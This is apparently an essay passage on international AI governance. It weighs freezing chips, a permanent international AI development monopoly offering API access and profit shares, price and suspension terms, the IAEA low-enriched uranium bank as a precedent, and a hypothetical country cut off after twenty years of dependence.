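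Forethought would rather start by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later. Persuading them to scrap chips they already had would be much harder. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. A stuck monopoly would face the same choice, and the case for freezing hardware is stronger if it might have to wait forty years. The longer its stock of chips kept growing, the more a government would gain by seizing them.

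One commenter wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry. This would mean destroying the factories, the machines that print advanced chips and many of the existing chips, and dispersing the people who know how to make chips. The commenter argued that if the deal then collapsed, everyone would be 10 to 20 years from frontier AI, which would leave enough time to negotiate again. A Plan A author called this "plausibly as good or better" but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had given up the rest. The commenter thought that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would fail after about five years of use.

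### Critics who reject the premise

According to thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so large sacrifices to slow it down aren't justified. If that is right, a monopoly or a halt adopted now might be in place for decades before anyone could build superintelligence. Researchers might also make little progress on alignment in that time, because the systems they need to study would not exist.

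Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is least likely to accept the terms that would attract China. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but a deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Forethought similarly worries that if the deal failed, China would be in a much better position to win the race that followed. The members of an international monopoly would also have to agree on their relative power at the start, and if alignment stayed unsolved, they would have to keep that agreement for as long as they waited for a solution.

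## A permanent monopoly on development with open access to its services

A country might object less to giving up frontier AI development forever if it could always use the resulting AI. Under this arrangement, one international body would develop the models, and governments, companies and individuals everywhere could use them. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy similarly reserved dangerous work for an international authority and licensed nations to do safe work. The idea appeals to people who think that most of AI's danger comes from building it and most of its benefit from using it.

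### What the body could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that leading AI countries and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. A monopoly could share few development resources, because chips, training methods and skilled staff would help other countries build their own models. It could still share its finished models, discoveries and profits.

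| What the body shares | What a country gets | Whether the body can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a controlled interface | Work done by models that stay on the body's machines | Yes, at once |
| Finished discoveries | For example, the formula for a drug | No |
| Profits | Money to spend on anything | Only future payments |
| Model weights | A working copy of the AI | No |

A controlled interface, usually called an API (application programming interface), lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the results. The provider can record every request, refuse some of them and close the customer's account.

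A country that has a finished discovery no longer needs the provider. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Those manufacturers could keep making seat belts even if their relations with Volvo broke down.

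Sharing the weights would effectively end the monopoly, since anyone who held them could run the model and train it further. If the model could do AI research, any country with a copy and enough chips could use it to work on a successor. The body could probably release old, weak models at little risk.

"Open access" may not include access to a model's weights. Dennis and colleagues count downloadable weights as one form of access. In Forethought's draft treaty, the project's "open-access" models are available to other countries through a paid API, and releasing weights is a separate decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

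### What MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI offer

MAGIC would begin by sharing medical and other scientific discoveries. Once it had checked that a result was safe to release, it could share the result with every member, because passing on information costs almost nothing, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out. Countries that had not signed the treaty would have no right to these results.

The plan is much vaguer about general-purpose AI. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share equitably in the wealth it creates but give no formula. They also mention systems "deployed by member states" without explaining whether each state would run its own copy, which would require MAGIC to share its weights.

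They cite the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, as a precedent for giving poorer countries access to medicines. That precedent is mixed, because TRIPS also required most of these countries to grant drug patents, and they needed a declaration in 2001 to confirm that they could license generic copies without the patent holder's consent.

Forethought makes a more specific offer to countries outside its proposed project. To be in good standing, a country must stay out of frontier training and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return, it gets API access, AI-related trade, a fraction of the profits, and a promised "fair share" (which the draft doesn't define) of newly valuable resources. Members also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on their own soil. Countries that lose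 good standing lose all of this.

The plan's summary describes the API access as "cheap" and "restricted". The draft treaty mentions only the ability to buy access and sets no limit on the price, and the project chooses which models to offer. Only members get the right to buy frontier chips, so other countries might have little hardware to run large models themselves.

The share of profits is easier to estimate. Countries in good standing would split the 10% of equity reserved for them, half equally and half by population. If 150 countries with a combined 6 billion people qualified, and the project paid out a $1 trillion profit in proportion to equity, a country of 60 million would get about $830 million, or $14 a person. A country of one million would get about $340 million, or $340 a person. Neither would get a board seat this way, because Forethought reserves seats for countries with more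 than 1% of the investment.

Other plans also use trade to pressure states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one in which a state could be certified as compliant only if it restricted its trade in AI products with uncertified states.

### Which objections access answers

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five grounds, including human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and inventors' reliance on knowledge that people built up together. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think people probably have that right too.

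A permanent monopoly could satisfy people's claim to benefit from AI and still deny them any say in how the monopoly is run. Giving everyone good, cheap AI would answer the objection that permanence would keep most of the world poor. It would also weaken the objection about lost competition, since companies everywhere could compete to build products on the monopoly's models. But a country or group could still capture the body running the monopoly, and would then control a service that every country used.

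Access also does much less for self-determination than for prosperity. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. Access lets a country adopt AI and perhaps regulate how people use it at home, but it doesn't help the country develop AI, which a permanent ban would prevent.

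A defender could reply that most countries will never build frontier AI and already depend on foreign companies that can deny them access. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. A monopoly that guaranteed access might treat some of these countries better than the market does.

But the same lists also show how competition benefits a small country. OpenAI and Anthropic excluded Venezuela, and Google didn't. Libya was on Anthropic's list only. People in the countries that all three companies excluded could still download models such as Meta's Llama, if they could get the computing power to run them. Under a monopoly, one decision about access would replace three, and nobody could legally build a new rival.

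Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that benefit sharing is unnecessary, because falling prices and free models may spread AI without it. That argument relies on competition, so countries joining a permanent monopoly would need their access written into the treaty.

### The terms a user would need

The body could meet a requirement of equal treatment in ways that leave users outside its member countries far behind. It might offer everyone the same model but answer members' requests first when chips are scarce, or release each new model to members a year early. A country could reasonably accept limits on dangerous uses, such as designing pathogens, but it would have more reason to object if members' armies had a version without those limits.

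Price rules would matter more than they do now. Suppose a service costs the body $2 to provide, nobody would pay more than $10 for it, and demand falls evenly between those prices. Competing sellers would push the price down toward $2. A profit-maximizing monopolist would charge $6 and sell half as much. Under Forethought's plan, the reserved equity would give countries in good standing a combined 40 cents of the extra $4, and the other shareholders would keep the rest.

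The treaty could cap prices at cost plus a small margin. It would also have to settle whether fairness means the same price for everyone or a price that everyone can afford. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription costs at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. Processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens with one of Anthropic's models cost about $18, or 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Dennis and colleagues discuss charging rich countries more, but buyers there could avoid the higher price by pretending to be in a poorer country.

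The original Intelsat, by contrast, banned price discrimination, which was one reason it lost the support of rich countries. Its members also had free access to all its inventions and technical data and could own their ground stations, according to Forethought. An AI monopoly could not share its technical data without helping its users compete with it.

Users would also need a way to appeal being cut off. Under Forethought's draft, shareholders decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing. The draft provides no hearing, notice period or independent judge, and a member that accuses a country could vote on its case. Restoring a country's standing would presumably also take a two-thirds vote, in which case the United States could use its veto to keep any country out indefinitely.

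### The nuclear fuel bank

The closest precedent for guaranteed supply is a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reactors usually run on this uranium, but the plants that make it can also make material for bombs. Countries that trust their fuel supply have less reason to build such plants. NTI (2019), the American charity that proposed the bank, described it as a way for countries to get fuel without paying for enrichment at home.

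In 2006, NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the fuel bank if the IAEA raised another $100 million. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and it opened in October 2019. It holds 90 metric tons of uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA. Donors gave $150 million in total, which the agency expects to cover 20 years of costs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

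According to Rauf (2015), a country can use the IAEA's fuel bank only if it has lost its supply and can't buy fuel anywhere else. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA, be complying with it, and pay the whole cost of replacing the fuel it takes. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed, so the country doesn't have to win a vote (IAEA 2017).

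The hardest argument arose because some potential suppliers of uranium to the bank wanted to keep a right to approve each later transfer, known as a "flag". The agency's staff objected that a guarantee a supplier could veto would be worth little. Rauf concludes that the IAEA should buy only from sellers who give up that right. The members of an AI monopoly would face the same problem if the service ran on one country's chips, in that country's data centers, under its export laws.

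The bank has shown that governments can agree on supply rules in advance, pay for a reserve and let an international body own it. The IAEA was still maintaining the bank in September 2025, when a team of experts reviewed its safety, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). But the IAEA describes deliveries into the bank in 2019 and none out of it, so nobody knows how it would work in a serious dispute.

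The IAEA fuel bank also offers little evidence that countries will give up production in exchange for guaranteed supply, because it never required them to. The IAEA stresses that its members keep the right to build their own fuel plants. Rauf puts the bank's stock at three reactor reloads, compared with the more than 380 that commercial suppliers sell each year. Under an AI monopoly, there would be no such commercial market to fall back on.

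A supply of uranium is also easier to guarantee than access to a service. Uranium keeps for many years, and a supplier can't switch it off after delivery. A reserve of AI services would need working data centers in a neutral country, a reasonably recent model and staff who did not answer to the monopoly's board. It would also need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves another copy to steal.

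### How the bargain could go wrong

The body could withdraw access to punish a country for something unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries might come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services, and that the states controlling it could then threaten to cut them off unless they adopted certain policies. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country could be worse off after a broken promise of benefits than if it had been promised nothing, because it would have planned around those benefits.

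This threat would grow as local skills faded. If 5% of a country's frontier AI specialists left the field every year and nobody replaced them, 36% would remain after twenty years. At 10% a year, 12% would remain. Many of the best might also move to the monopoly, since no one else could offer them the same work. Even with several employers competing for them, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, according to 2022 figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. A permanent monopoly could fund university courses and research on small models in every country, but neither would give anyone experience of training a large one.

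The body would also control the content rules for every user. Countries disagree about blasphemy, defamation, abortion and the history of their own wars. If the body wrote every rule, a few governments would decide what the most capable AI would discuss everywhere. If it let each government write its own rules, a dictatorship could order the AI to report dissidents. The body could instead set a short list of worldwide prohibitions and basic protections for users, and leave the rest to national law. But someone would still have to write that list, and people who disliked it could not switch to another provider. A permanent monopoly could therefore lock in values through its service even if it never interfered in any country's politics.

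Some users would try to do harm, and a single provider could notice a suspicious pattern across many accounts that rival companies would each see only in part. Dennis and colleagues recommend controlled interfaces partly for this reason. But one organization would then be able to read the requests of the world's companies, lawyers and foreign ministries. Even a low error rate would also produce many mistakes. If the service handled 10 billion requests a day and wrongly refused one in 10,000, it would wrongly refuse a million a day, too many for people to review.

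Customers could also copy the monopoly's models by distillation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that developers may restrict their interfaces to prevent this, and that the restrictions can block uses with large social benefits. A start-up building a medical service for rural clinics may send as many requests as someone copying the model, so strict limits on requests would hurt both. Loose limits would let customers copy more of the models' abilities each year, which matters more for a permanent monopoly than for one that lasts a decade. The monopoly would probably respond by keeping its most capable models to itself, so the open access it had promised would cover only weaker ones.

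### A country cut off after twenty years

Suppose a country of 40 million people signs up in 2035 under terms like those in Forethought's draft. It never joins as a member, but it stays in good standing and pays its bills. By 2055 its hospitals, tax office, farms and power grid all use the project's AI. Then a founding member accuses the country of a cyberattack, which it denies. The shareholders vote by a two-thirds majority to end its good standing.

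The country immediately loses access to the interface, its share of the profits and its trade in AI products. It also loses the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, just as it enters a serious dispute with one of them. It keeps the drug formulas and crop designs it already has.

Suppose AI services account for 30% of a country's output in 2055, and people and old software could replace a third of that within a year. Cutting the country off from the monopoly's services would then cost it about 20% of a year's output. In 2037, when AI services made up only 3% of output, a cutoff would have cost 2%. A government asked to give up something worth 5% of a year's output to avoid a cutoff would have refused in 2037 but would probably agree in 2055, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

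It could not realistically build its own system. It never had the right to buy frontier chips, its remaining specialists learned methods that are twenty years old, and training above the threshold would break another condition of good standing. It might buy access secretly through a neighbor, but the neighbor would risk its own standing.

A reserve that copied the fuel bank's rules might not help either. To supply a country from the bank, the IAEA requires that its board have no open question about whether the country is following its inspection agreement. Under a similar rule for AI, this country could not use the reserve while the accusation was being investigated. The reserve could have worked as intended if the dispute had been unrelated to compliance, such as one over fishing rights.

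Better terms for suspending a country's access would reduce the damage. An independent tribunal could hear the case within six months, and services would continue until it ruled. Members would fairly object that they might be supplying an attacker in the meantime, so the body could suspend military and cybersecurity uses at once and keep serving hospitals and the power grid. It could not separate these uses perfectly, because they all rely on the same model. If essential services took a tenth of the country's normal computing, a reserve for them would need that much capacity ready at all times.

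The tribunal's ruling would still have effect only if the body obeyed it. The best protection might be the body's other customers, who could start keeping their own engineers and older systems if they saw one country treated unfairly. But protesting would be risky for them too, because the same shareholders would decide their standing.

If the monopoly had ended in 2045, the country could have looked for another developer. Some might have refused for the same reason, but the country would have needed only one to agree.
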